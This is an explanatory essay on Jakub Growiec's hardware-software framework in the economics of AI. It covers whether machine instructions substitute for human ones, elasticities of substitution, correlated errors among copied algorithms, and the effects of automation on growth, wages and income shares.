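# Does it matter whether a person or a machine acts or gives the instructions? The substitutability claim in the economics of AI

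## What the claim says and where it comes from

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour (people). Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, instead divides them into "hardware", which performs physical action, and "software", which supplies the instructions. Both categories include people and machines. From this division he argues that the same actions give the same outcome whether a person or a machine performs them, and that instructions with the same information content give the same outcome whether a brain or a computer produced them. If he is right, a machine can stand in for a person in any task that both can do, whether physical or mental.

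### Energy and information

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) start from physics in *Hardware and Software*, a Brookings Institution working paper. They argue that all output comes from physical action that somebody or something started on purpose. Production reduces entropy locally by putting matter into an order it would not fall into by chance. This takes energy and information about what to do and how. A loaf of bread, for example, needs kneading and heat as well as a recipe. Office work also involves physical action, because speaking, typing and running a processor all use energy.

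Growiec and colleagues write this as a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

$$\text{Output} = F(X, S), \qquad F(0,S) = F(X,0) = 0$$

Here $X$ is hardware and $S$ is software. The two zeros mean that nothing is produced without both, just as baking bread takes both a kitchen and a recipe. A producer can sometimes make up for cruder software with more hardware, or the reverse, but only within limits. The formula leaves out raw materials, energy and data, which Growiec and colleagues assume are cheap enough never to limit production.

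### Four inputs

People and machines can each supply action and each supply instructions, which gives four inputs:

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** (performs physical action) | Human physical labour, $L$ | Physical capital, $K$, including computers and robots |
| **Software** (supplies instructions) | Human cognitive work, $H$ | Digital software, $\Psi$, from spreadsheets to AI |

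The usual division into capital and labour follows the columns of this table, while Growiec's follows the rows. A worker therefore appears in two cells. A bricklayer's lifting belongs to $L$, and judging where the next brick goes belongs to $H$. A welding robot also appears in two cells, one for its arm and one for its program.

Physical labour excludes all skill and know-how, and physical capital excludes any code that a machine stores. Growiec and colleagues hold that physical work, as a physicist measures it, varies in amount and never in quality. So a lorry that carries a bigger load on the same fuel counts as more capital, while a more precise tool counts as better software. These definitions make the claim about actions easier to accept, because anything that makes one performance more skilful than another already counts as software. Only force and motion remain, and it is hard to see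 how their origin could matter, so the claim about instructions is the more substantive one.

Growiec and colleagues argue that economists came to divide inputs into capital and labour because, for most of the industrial era, that division nearly matched the one between hardware and software. Machines supplied most of the force and people supplied the instructions, with exceptions such as the Jacquard loom of 1804, which read its patterns from punched cards. Setting both human physical labour and digital software to zero reduces their model to the textbook one, in which the inputs are physical capital and human knowledge and skill. Capital and labour then look like complements, but on Growiec's account this is only because they were standing in for hardware and software.

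He distinguishes mechanization from automation for the same reason. Mechanization means replacing human physical labour with machines, within hardware, while automation means replacing human cognitive work with digital programs, within software. Growiec and colleagues date large-scale mechanization from about 1800 and automation, apart from forerunners, from about 1980. They call it "false comfort" to cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that new jobs always replace old ones. That period showed that mechanizing physical labour raises demand for human cognitive work, but not what happens when machines take over the cognitive work.

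### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose a firm answers customers' letters with clerks and a program, and the program's hourly price falls by one per cent while the clerks' wage stays the same. The firm raises its ratio of program hours to clerk hours by two per cent if the elasticity is 2, and by half of one per cent if it is 0.5.

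The gap widens when the price change is large. If the program's price halves to €10 and the elasticity stays constant at 2, the firm ends up with four program hours for every clerk hour, and the clerks' share of its spending falls from a half to a third. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, the firm ends up with only about 1.4 program hours per clerk hour, and the clerks' share rises to about 59 per cent.

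The dividing line is an elasticity of one. Above it, inputs are gross substitutes; below it, they are gross complements. Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule for complements, which is that income flows disproportionately to whichever input is scarce. At the far end are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity, where a buyer simply takes the cheaper one. The simplest version of the framework assumes perfect substitution within each row of the table, and so it just adds the inputs up:

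$$\text{Output} = F(L + K,\; H + \Psi)$$

Adding $H$ and $\Psi$ is a strong assumption because it means a unit of instructions from a program is worth exactly as much as a unit from a person.

### The wording of the claim

Growiec justifies the plus signs by claiming that the origin of an action or instruction doesn't affect its result. Growiec (2023) puts this most plainly in *Industry 4.0?*, arguing that two identical physical actions should have identical results, whether a person or a machine carries them out. He applies the same reasoning to instructions, whether a brain or a digital device generates them. The 2024 Brookings paper states the condition more carefully, requiring that "the actual information content of instructions" be the same.

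The change is an improvement because people and machines rarely take instructions in the same form. A recipe for a cook and a control program for an industrial oven may have almost no words in common and still contain the same information about the loaf. But the new condition is also harder to check. A cook fills gaps in the recipe from experience, and those additions are software too, so anyone checking whether two sets of instructions match would have to include the parts nobody wrote down.

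Growiec writes "should" in both versions. He and his co-authors call the idea an "intuitive property" and use it to justify the form of their equations. It is a premise of the framework rather than a finding.

Part of the idea comes from the economist Paul Romer, whose work of 1986 and 1990 treated technology as a stock of instructions that any number of people can use at once without using it up. Growiec and colleagues say that their novelty is to let machines apply those instructions as well as people. In their notation:

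$$H = A\,h\,N, \qquad \Psi = A\,\psi\,\chi K$$

$A$ is the stock of known instructions, called the "repository of codes". Human cognitive work is $A$ multiplied by workers' average skill, $h$, and their number, $N$. Digital software is the same $A$ multiplied by $\psi$, the degree to which programs can perform the tasks in it, and by $\chi K$, the amount of computing equipment.

Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that people and programs may have different sets of codes available, and they let the ratio of $\psi$ to $h$ account for the difference. The model therefore treats a program that does a job badly as a smaller quantity of software, not as a different kind of thing. It has no separate term for who or what issued an instruction, so it has no natural place for any effect a message's origin might have apart from the message's quality.

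The framework developed over several works. A forerunner, *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, argued that each new era redefines the key inputs of production. *The Hardware-Software Model* then set out the main pattern, in which hardware and software are complements and the components of each are substitutes. In the book chapter *Hardware and Software* (2022), which has the same title as the later Brookings paper, Growiec reduced the requirements of production to physical action and a code describing it. Growiec's slides also list a journal article, *What Will Drive Global Economic Growth in the Digital Age?* (2023), among the main papers on the subject.

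### Three statements that are easy to run together

People can easily move from "the same instructions give the same outcome" to "machines will replace people" without noticing, which causes a good deal of confusion. There are three separate statements here.

The same-outcome claim is that if two performances are alike, their source makes no further difference. This implies nothing about whether a machine can match a person at any particular job, so someone could accept the claim in full and still believe that computers will never write a decent contract.

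The coverage condition is that machines can supply every action and every instruction a task needs. Whether it holds is a question about technology. The Brookings paper assumes that no physical obstacle prevents digital software from performing any cognitive task that a person can perform. It adds the proviso that preferences or institutions must not block the build-up of the necessary computing power. In *Industry 4.0?* Growiec is more guarded, writing that "we do not know yet" whether all essential tasks will become automatable. The two positions are compatible, since the absence of a physical obstacle does not guarantee that anyone will build the machine. But the physical argument is the weaker support for a forecast, and readers who see only the Brookings paper may come away with more confidence than Growiec expressed a year earlier.

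The last statement is that people and machines are gross substitutes in the economy as a whole. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short summary for a general audience, Growiec (2025) explains why he does not believe this of cognitive work today. Within any one task, a program and a person are alternative sources of instructions. But tasks depend on one another, and some still require human thought, so human cognitive work and digital software remain complements in the aggregate. He expects them to become substitutes once there is transformative AI, which he defines as AI that allows full automation of every economically essential cognitive task.

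To make room for both possibilities, Growiec replaces the plus signs with more flexible functions:

$$\text{Output} = F\big(G_1(L,K),\; G_2(H,\Psi)\big)$$

He keeps the elasticity above one inside $G_1$, which covers physical action. Inside $G_2$, which covers instructions, he puts it above one if machines can do every essential step (full automation) and below one if at least one essential step remains for people alone (partial automation). He and his co-authors chose a value below one for the United States between 1968 and 2019. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which applies the framework to growth and existential risk from AI, also ties the choice to whether full automation is possible, since substitutability in information processing implies that all tasks can be automated.

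So the conclusion about the economy does not follow from the same-outcome claim without the coverage condition. Nor does the conclusion strictly require the same-outcome claim. Hauliers replaced horses with lorries even though a lorry does not do what a horse does; customers only had to accept one service in place of the other at the right price. Evidence against one of the three statements may therefore not count against the others. If the same advice works less well when people learn that a program wrote it, that is evidence against the same-outcome claim but has no bearing on what programs can write. If there is a task that no machine can do, the coverage condition fails, but the same-outcome claim could still be true.

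### Board games

In March 2016, in Seoul, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Aja Huang, a programmer at DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, sat at the board, read each of the program's moves from a screen and placed the stone. In Growiec's terms, digital software chose AlphaGo's moves and human physical labour carried them out, while Lee both chose his moves and placed his own stones. The stones Huang placed surrounded territory and captured Lee's stones exactly as they would have if Huang had chosen the moves himself.

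The games also show that the same-outcome claim can hold when the coverage condition does not. In 1990, a good Go move would have had the same effect on the board whatever its source, but programs could not find enough good moves. No program beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap until October 2015, when AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui.

Games are the easiest case for Growiec, for reasons that rarely hold elsewhere. A move is a complete instruction, so whoever places the stone has nothing to interpret or improve. A Go board has 361 points, and choosing one of them, or passing, takes about 8.5 bits of information. Anyone can see whether two moves have the same information content. The rules that decide what a move does refer only to the position on the board. Around the turn of 2017, a later version of AlphaGo played professionals online under the account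 names Magister and Master and won 60 games in a row. The server could run those games using the coordinates of each move, without any information about who the player was.

Even in chess, the claim is safest when applied only to the position on the board. The result of a game also depends on the opponent, who may play more timidly against a famous program than against a stranger making the same moves. Chess organizers forbid players to take advice from a computer during a game, so a player can lose the point despite making a good move. Both complications apply to an instruction given to a nurse or a warehouse worker, who may care who gave it. Such an instruction is also less exact than a chess coordinate, so the worker has to work out what it means.

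## Economic theory: from identical outcomes to substitutable factors

Growiec reaches the plus signs in his formula by way of a single narrow task. He and his co-authors make the argument in words, but it is easier to check in symbols. Suppose a task uses $p$ units of instructions from people and $m$ units from machines, and one unit of either has the same information content. If the source makes no difference to the result, swapping a human unit for a machine unit leaves output where it was, and so does swapping the next one:

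$$f(p,m) = f(p-1,\,m+1) = \dots = f(0,\,p+m)$$

Output therefore depends only on the total, $p+m$. The same reasoning about force and motion gives $L+K$, which completes the additive formula, $F(L+K,\; H+\Psi)$.

The argument still holds if people and machines work at different speeds. If a machine does in one hour what takes a person three, each machine hour counts as three human hours, and the inputs still add up. But the derivation also requires that, after adjusting for speed, two people, two programs, or one of each produce the same output. This is plausible for moving crates but doubtful when output depends on how the workers interact, as when the second worker's job is to catch the first one's mistakes.

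Growiec also calls software "disembodied". A reader who commented on his short summary pointed out that software always has some physical body, and that the argument works as long as a different body could cause the same act of production.

### The same plus sign in older models

Economists were adding people and machines together within a task long before Growiec. In Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), producers can make each intermediate good by a method that relies on labour or by one that relies on machines, and they pick the cheaper. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), line up tasks in order of how well people do them compared with machines. Leaving out materials, the output of task $i$ is:

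$$y(i) = \begin{cases} k(i) + \gamma(i)\,l(i) & \text{if } i \le I \\ \gamma(i)\,l(i) & \text{if } i > I \end{cases}$$

Here $k(i)$ and $l(i)$ are the capital and labour used in task $i$, and $\gamma(i)$ is how much a unit of labour produces in that task relative to a unit of capital. Machines can do every task up to the threshold $I$ and none beyond it.

Within an automatable task, Acemoglu and Restrepo share Growiec's assumption that machines can substitute for people, but they don't base it on any premise about energy or information. They require only that the rest of the production process can use the task's output whether a person or a machine produced it. Their model also includes a threshold, $I$, that limits which tasks can be automated, and it lets new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. Growiec's baseline model has no such threshold. Growiec and colleagues expect AI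 eventually to handle research and strategic decisions too, including the creation of new tasks, so new tasks would not give people a lasting advantage.

Growiec's more general formula, $F\big(G_1(L,K),\; G_2(H,\Psi)\big)$, leaves room for a threshold. The usual choice for $G_2$ is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$G_2 = \big(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\Psi^{\omega}\big)^{1/\omega}, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{1}{1-\omega}$$

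The weight $\beta$ lies between zero and one. Setting $\omega = 1$ makes the formula a sum again, but with weights. When $\omega$ lies between zero and one, the elasticity is above one, and more software can always raise the total, even with no people. When $\omega$ is negative, the elasticity is below one, and the total has a ceiling. For example, with $\beta = 0.5$ and an elasticity of 0.5, $G_2$ can never exceed $2H$, however many programs are running.

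Growiec's choice of an elasticity below one in $G_2$ when the coverage condition fails is consistent with the same-outcome claim.

### One step that only people can do

A hypothetical firm sells checked translations. Each translation takes one hour to draft and one hour to check against the original. People and machines are equally fast and accurate at any step that both can do, so the same-outcome claim holds by assumption. The staff have 100 hours in total.

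Without machines, they spend 50 hours on each step and finish 50 translations. Now let the firm add $M$ machine hours. If machines can do both steps, the firm has $100+M$ interchangeable hours and each translation uses two of them. If machines can only draft, the staff shift towards checking until all of them are checking, and output stops at 100:

$$\text{Both steps: } \frac{100+M}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Drafting only: } \min\left(\frac{100+M}{2},\; 100\right)$$

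The table also gives the staff's pay, measured in translations. The pay is calculated for a competitive market, in which an hour of work earns what one more hour of the same work would add to output.

| Machine hours | Output, drafting only | Staff pay, drafting only | Output, both steps | Staff pay, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 to 100 | 100 | 50 |
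| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 550 | 50 |

Up to 100 machine hours, the two cases are identical because a machine hour adds half a translation, as a staff hour does, making the inputs perfect substitutes. Beyond that point, if machines can only draft, another machine hour adds nothing, while another staff hour adds a whole translation. The staff's pay doubles to 100 translations, which is the firm's entire output. If machines can also check, the staff's pay stays at 50 translations while output rises to 550, so their share falls to about 9 per cent.

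In the drafting-only firm with 1,000 machine hours, machine drafts are no worse than human ones, and the lack of substitutability comes entirely from the checking step. An economist who measured only this firm would find no substitutability and might wrongly conclude that the machine drafts were inferior. An economy contains a huge number of tasks with different mixtures of human and machine steps, so in the aggregate the sharp corner becomes a curve, which a function with an elasticity below one can approximate.

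The ceiling depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If a translation took ten one-hour steps, the staff alone would finish 10 translations, and with machines doing nine of the steps they would finish 100. If it took a hundred steps and machines did all but one, output would rise a hundredfold. Machines can therefore have enormous effects even as complements to people, and anyone who takes the word "complements" as reassurance that little will change is misreading the theory.

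The human step also has to be unavoidable. Growiec and colleagues count a step as essential only if it can't be bypassed and the whole task can't be replaced with another. A shop that can't automate the customer's signature on a paper receipt can stop asking for signatures. Listing the steps of a job as people do it today will therefore tend to overstate the number of bottlenecks.

*Augmented Human Capital* (2026) proposes a different way of combining people and programs. It divides cognitive work into a routine part, $h^C$, which AI can replace, and a part, $h^A$, which AI amplifies. The software term for a firm with a stock $D$ of digital labour is then:

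$$\sum_i h_i^C + \phi(D)\cdot \sum_i h_i^A \cdot D$$

The paper presents this as an extension of Growiec's split, but the change is substantial. Growiec adds digital software to human work, whereas this formula multiplies human work by digital labour, so digital labour contributes nothing without some amplifiable human skill. The translation firm produces much the same pattern without any special human ingredient. When machines draft and people check, each additional checker "amplifies" the machines, and the effect vanishes once machines can check too. The multiplication may just be how partial automation looks from outside the firm.

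### From partial to full automation

Growiec works out the general case in *Automation, Partial and Full* (2022), where tasks consist of complementary steps and machines become able to do more of them. As long as people still do at least one essential step, automating the others raises demand for people, because their step becomes the bottleneck, and workers' share of output tends to rise. Once machines can do the last step, people and machines switch from complements to substitutes, and workers' share starts to fall.

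The effect of automation on workers reverses abruptly when the last step of a task is automated. In a ten-step task, wages could rise as each of the first nine steps is automated, but those increases would not help economists predict the effect of automating the tenth. Economists would have to examine what machines can do, step by step, because the wage data would come from a period when workers still did at least one step.

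*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides the path more finely, into three stages. AI starts as a tool that complements people everywhere, then does some essential tasks alone while a fraction $\kappa$ still requires people, and finally can do all of them. During the middle stage, workers move into the tasks that machines can't do. Wages probably rise considerably for workers whose jobs consist of these "weak links", while workers whose jobs machines can do completely earn no more than the cost of using a machine instead. The switch can therefore reach translators, for example, years before plumbers, even though the economy-wide formula has a single elasticity.

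*The Economics of p(doom)* includes managerial, political and military decisions among the tasks that production depends on. If people keep making these decisions, human decision-making remains a bottleneck for everything downstream. The paper concludes that the most extreme growth scenarios require AI to take over decision-making. A society with the technology to meet the coverage condition could still choose not to meet it, by reserving some decisions for people.

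### What could refute the claim?

Everything above takes the same-outcome claim as given, and Growiec's definitions make the claim hard to dispute because they count all skill as software. Suppose a robot and a bricklayer are equally strong, but the robot builds a crooked wall. Growiec would blame the robot's program. If the robot had made exactly the bricklayer's movements, with the same force at every moment, the wall would have been straight. That is as certain as mechanics, but no wall anyone could build would be evidence against it.

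The claim about instructions can also be protected from refutation. If nurses follow a doctor's written plan well and a program's badly, a defender can reply that the two plans must have differed in information content. To make the claim testable, someone has to decide what counts as the same content before seeing the results. An obvious standard is identical wording. Researchers could give two groups the same text, tell one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did, and compare what they do. A difference between the groups would refute the claim on that standard.

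The defender's last possible reply is that the source label is itself information. A nurse who learns that a senior surgeon wrote the plan has learned something about how reliable it is. On this wider reading, the two groups received different content and the claim still stands, but it no longer supports Growiec's conclusion. If content includes who the author is, a machine cannot truthfully supply the content of a message from a surgeon, so the claim does not imply that a machine can replace the surgeon. Growiec and colleagues' phrase "actual information content of instructions" better fits the narrower reading, in which content means the instructions alone. Only that reading can support the plus sign, but on that reading the claim may be false.

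Similar circular reasoning can occur at the level of the economy. If economists infer from a low elasticity of substitution that some step still requires a human, and then use that step to explain the low elasticity, no data could contradict them. They can avoid this by testing directly whether machines can do each step. Suppose machines passed trials on every step of a job, cost less than people, and faced no legal restrictions, yet firms kept employing people in a fixed ratio to machines. That would be strong evidence against the framework. But the list of steps might omit a skill that is hard to write down, so the trials would also have to cover whole jobs.

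Growiec's version of the claim is true by definition, but it is still useful because it requires people to identify whether a machine's poor result comes from weak motors or a weak program. It cannot support a forecast, which has to rest on the coverage condition and on measurements of how good the programs are.

Physical work, as Growiec and colleagues define it, has no quality to improve, so all technical progress must improve software. This limits the growth they forecast. In Growiec's slides, allowing progress to improve hardware too turns steady growth under full automation into explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Growiec also has an argument for limiting hardware progress that doesn't depend on the definition. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that physical processes, including computation, must use, so energy efficiency can't keep improving forever.

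### Equal results at unequal cost

The same-outcome claim does not cover price, but when two inputs are perfect substitutes, even a small price difference determines which one gets all the work. If a clerk costs €30 an hour, clerks get all the work when equivalent program time costs €31 and none when it costs €29. Growiec therefore expects that, after transformative AI, people will be employed only as long as they are price-competitive with it.

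If a program drafts a contract as well as a lawyer but uses €500 of computing, the lawyer can still compete by charging less than €500. The cost of the machine sets an upper limit on the wage, and that limit can be high or low depending on the price of chips, electricity and robots. Even if AI can do a job, whether it will do so depends on whether it costs less than a person.

Machine time may also be scarce. Suppose an hour of it yields 10 research reports or 4 customer letters, while an hour of a person's time yields 1 report or 2 letters. The machine is better at both, but it could produce 2.5 reports in the time it takes to write a letter, while the person could produce only half a report in the time they take to write one. A firm short of machine time therefore has people write the letters. Economists call this comparative advantage. It keeps people in work while machine time is scarce,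 but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage. Once machine time is plentiful enough for machines to write letters too, the price of a letter falls to the price of a quarter of an hour of machine time, and an hour of the person's time earns only half as much as an hour of machine time.

Prices may also differ from costs. Growiec and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that training a leading AI model is very expensive while copying it is nearly free, which favours a few large suppliers. They suspect that AI companies currently charge low prices to grow quickly. If so, some of today's replacement of people by programs results from this pricing strategy, and could reverse when suppliers raise prices to recover their money.

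### Copies are not independent sources

Easy copying is a more serious problem for the plus sign. In Growiec's formula, doubling the computing equipment doubles the amount of digital software. This is reasonable when the copies do different jobs, as when a thousand copies of a translation program translate a thousand contracts, but not when they all answer the same question.

Take three judges who each reach the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

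$$0.8^3 + 3\,(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If a panel has three judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent, its majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Three copies of one judge, given the same file, all make the same mistakes, so their majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. A program that was right 85 per cent of the time would be more accurate than each judge, but three copies of it would still be less accurate than the panel.

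Suppose a court replaces the judges one at a time with copies of an equally accurate program whose errors are independent of the judges' errors. Accuracy stays at 89.6 per cent after the first replacement. The second lowers it to 80 per cent, because the two copies always vote together and outvote the remaining judge. The third has no further effect. Comparing the program with a single judge would have shown perfect substitutability and would not have revealed the drop in accuracy after the second replacement.

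This is consistent with the narrow same-outcome claim, since each vote counts the same whoever casts it. But it does not follow that the quantities can be added together. A second copy's verdict adds no information to the first's, so a defender of the formula could count the two copies as one unit of software. But then $\Psi$ would no longer rise in proportion to computing equipment, and Growiec's growth results depend on that proportion.

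In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan use "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They prove that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall after all of them adopt a more accurate algorithm, even when no unexpected shock hits it. An example with invented numbers has the same structure. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom, Anna, is good, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiter ranks Anna first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent, and the recruiters err independently. An algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent.

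If both firms use recruiters, one of them hires Anna 88 per cent of the time. The first firm picks her in 60 per cent of cases, and when it doesn't, the second firm makes a fresh ranking and picks her 70 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and one of them hires Anna only 85 per cent of the time. Yet each firm improves its chance of hiring her by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both switch, and each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 44 to 42.5 per cent.

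Later studies looked for shared errors in real systems. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial classifiers and found some people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, it mostly did so on people whom another system already classified correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers therefore restores only part of the lost independence.

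Human judges aren't fully independent either, since they attend the same law schools and read the same newspapers. If three judges share one opinion in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, their panel is right 84.8 per cent of the time, and its advantage over copies shrinks by half. The effect of replacing people with machines therefore depends on how correlated people's judgments are compared with machines' judgments, but only in work that relies on second opinions, such as refereeing, auditing and medical review. For most routine instructions, where each copy has its own job, the plus sign is a fair approximation.

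### Growth and wages if machines can do everything

Suppose, then, that the coverage condition holds and that copies add up. Human cognitive work grows with the number of people, while digital software grows with computing equipment, which a society can accumulate without limit. Eventually the human part of the sum $H+\Psi$ is negligible. Know-how also keeps improving, so software outgrows hardware and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Since no amount of additional software can lift output past a ceiling set by the available hardware, output ends up proportional to physical capital:

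$$\text{Output} \approx aK, \qquad g = s\,a - \delta$$

Here $a$ is output per unit of capital, $s$ is the share of output that society invests, $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out, and $g$ is the growth rate. With invented values of $a = 0.5$, $s = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year indefinitely. If the coverage condition fails, human work stays in the formula and limits growth. In the simplest version, growth then depends on know-how that makes people more productive in the tasks machines can't do.

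*The Economics of p(doom)* forecasts that growth under full automation would approach the rate at which computing equipment has accumulated, which it puts at 20 to 30 per cent a year. World output has grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year. The forecast deserves some caution because computing grew that fast while it was a small part of the economy and could draw investment, energy and skilled people from the rest. An economy made up mostly of computers and robots would have no such larger economy to draw on. The size of the forecast depends heavily on the paper's assumption that energy and other complementary equipment will be sufficiently available.

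The link between full automation and fast growth is looser than the argument suggests. *The Economics of p(doom)* holds that fully automating either production or research is enough for growth to accelerate at least tenfold, and that partial automation is not. But Growiec's slides include a case in which partial automation leads to the same growth formula. In that case, research uses machines and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, so know-how grows fast enough to make up for the scarcity of human work. An observer then could not tell from rapid growth whether machines had become substitutes for people.

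The effect on income shares is clearer, because income flows towards whatever is scarce. Growiec and colleagues track the shares of physical capital, human cognitive work and AI through the stages described in their 2026 paper. As long as some essential tasks need people, the AI share rises for a while and then falls towards zero, leaving capital and people to divide the income. This is partly because spending shifts to the tasks that remain expensive as automated tasks become cheap, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Under full automation, the AI share may rise sharply at first and then also fall towards zero, but the human share goes to zero too, and the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital receive practically all the income.

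Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* notes that almost any economic model predicts higher output and a smaller labour share under full automation, but that theory alone doesn't determine the level of wages. The elasticity makes a large difference. In $G_2$ with equal weights and an elasticity of 2, suppose that digital software grows from parity with human work to a hundred times as much, and that hardware keeps pace. The combined quantity of instructions then rises about thirtyfold. The human share of the income from instructions drops from 50 to about 9 per cent, but the wage rises to five and a half times its original level. With perfect substitutes, as in the translation firm, the share also drops, but the wage doesn't change.

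Growiec and colleagues likewise predict constant wages under perfect substitution and perfect competition, and wages that grow more slowly than output under imperfect substitution. Their additive formula implies a worse outcome for cognitive work if know-how keeps improving. The income that goes to software, which people and programs share, falls towards zero as a share of output. Output per unit of computing equipment levels off, so the pay for each unit of instructions also falls towards zero. Physical labour does better because it can substitute for the scarce input, and its pay settles at whatever an equivalent machine earns. Growiec and colleagues partly acknowledge this in 2026, writing that a shortage of robots might temporarily favour manual workers over cognitive ones.

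Estimates from past data are more optimistic. Kausik (2026) calculates the labour share at which wages would be highest, and finds that the actual share is above it in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. Further automation should therefore raise wages there even as it reduces labour's share. By the same estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But wages would fall once automation pushed the actual share below the wage-maximizing level, and under full automation the share keeps falling towards zero.

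People who own capital would have income from it even if wages collapsed, so the outcome for most households depends on who owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues report American Gini indices of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. They conclude that taxes on AI services would eventually raise little revenue, because the AI share of income goes to zero. Reducing inequality lastingly would require spreading the ownership of physical capital or taxing the income from it.

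## Economy-wide and industry data: how far machines have substituted for people

National statistics record hours worked and money invested, and neither divides into hardware and software in Growiec's sense. Growiec and colleagues therefore had to build their own series to apply the framework to the United States from 1968 to 2019. They call the result a first attempt, and how they built it affects how much readers can rely on the later numbers.

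### Splitting hours and investment

For labour, they used O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes nearly 1,000 occupations. They picked seven manual items, such as controlling machines, making repetitive motions and manual dexterity, took their average importance in an occupation as the manual share of its work, and counted the rest as cognitive. They then multiplied the shares by hours worked. On this measure, cognitive work made up about 64 per cent of American labour in 2019, six percentage points more than in 1968.

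The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the occupational descriptions come from a single date. In the data, a secretary in 1968 has the same mix of manual and cognitive work as one in 2019, so the cognitive share can change only when people move between occupations.

Capital was harder to divide between hardware and software. Growiec and colleagues counted buildings and other structures entirely as hardware, and intellectual property products entirely as software, although that category also includes research spending and film originals. No statistics separate the machine from its code for 25 types of equipment, so they assumed that equipment used in manual jobs is mostly hardware and equipment used in cognitive jobs is mostly software. Furniture is one of the 25 types, so an accountant's desk would count largely as digital software. They call the assumption tentative and say they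 lack the data to check it. They also note that software is hard to value because copying it costs almost nothing.

In the series, digital software rises only from about 43 per cent of American capital in 1968 to about 48 per cent in 2019. The 1968 figure is oddly high. Few offices had a computer then, and Growiec dates large-scale automation to more than a decade later, so the series must include a good deal that isn't software.

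As a check, Growiec and colleagues used data on how tasks changed within West German jobs, drew straight lines through the four dates available, and applied the trends to the United States. The cognitive share of labour then rises by 29 percentage points instead of six, and the software share of capital by 34 points instead of five. Digital software accounts for 47 per cent of economic growth instead of 28. Because the results change so much, the historical series can't establish much about the size of each input.

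### The elasticities in the Brookings calibration

Growiec and colleagues used these series to estimate the three elasticities in the flexible version of the formula, $F\big(G_1(L,K),\; G_2(H,\Psi)\big)$. They found that physical labour and machines are perfect substitutes. Human cognitive work and digital software are complements, with an elasticity of 0.36. Hardware as a whole and software as a whole are also complements, with an elasticity of 0.83.

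They chose all of these values, rather than estimating them, so that the model would roughly reproduce three averages: GDP growth of 2.7 per cent a year, a labour share of income of 61 per cent, and an hourly wage about 10 per cent higher for cognitive than for manual work. They also ruled out values that made the labour share or the wage gap swing implausibly. With the chosen values, the model produces a labour share of 60 per cent and a wage gap of 17 per cent.

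Three averages and a plausibility check are too little evidence to set six numbers in the production function and a rate of technical progress with any confidence. Other combinations might match the averages just as well, and without standard errors we can't tell whether 0.36 fits the data better than 0.6. The West German check gave a similar figure, 0.39, but this is less reassuring than it looks because Growiec and colleagues again chose values to match broad averages. The calibration shows that the framework can be made consistent with American history, but it doesn't measure how easily programs replaced thought.

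The 0.36 is still worth working through, because it shows how strong an assumption of complementarity can be. With the paper's values of $\beta = 0.71$ and $\omega = -1.74$, and each input measured relative to its sample average, the software total is:

$$S = \big(0.71\,H^{-1.74} + 0.29\,\Psi^{-1.74}\big)^{-1/1.74}$$

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and digital software then doubles while human cognitive work stays the same. Since $2^{-1.74}$ is about 0.30, the bracket becomes $0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.30 \approx 0.797$, and the total rises to 1.14. If programs and people were perfect substitutes with the same weights, the total would be $0.71 + 0.29 \times 2 = 1.29$. The table continues the calculation and adds people's share of the income that goes to instructions.

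| Digital software | Total, elasticity 0.36 | Total, perfect substitutes | People's share, elasticity 0.36 | People's share, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Doubled | 1.14 | 1.29 | 89% | 55% |
| Ten times | 1.21 | 3.61 | 99% | 20% |
| Without limit | 1.22 | no ceiling | approaches 100% | approaches 0% |

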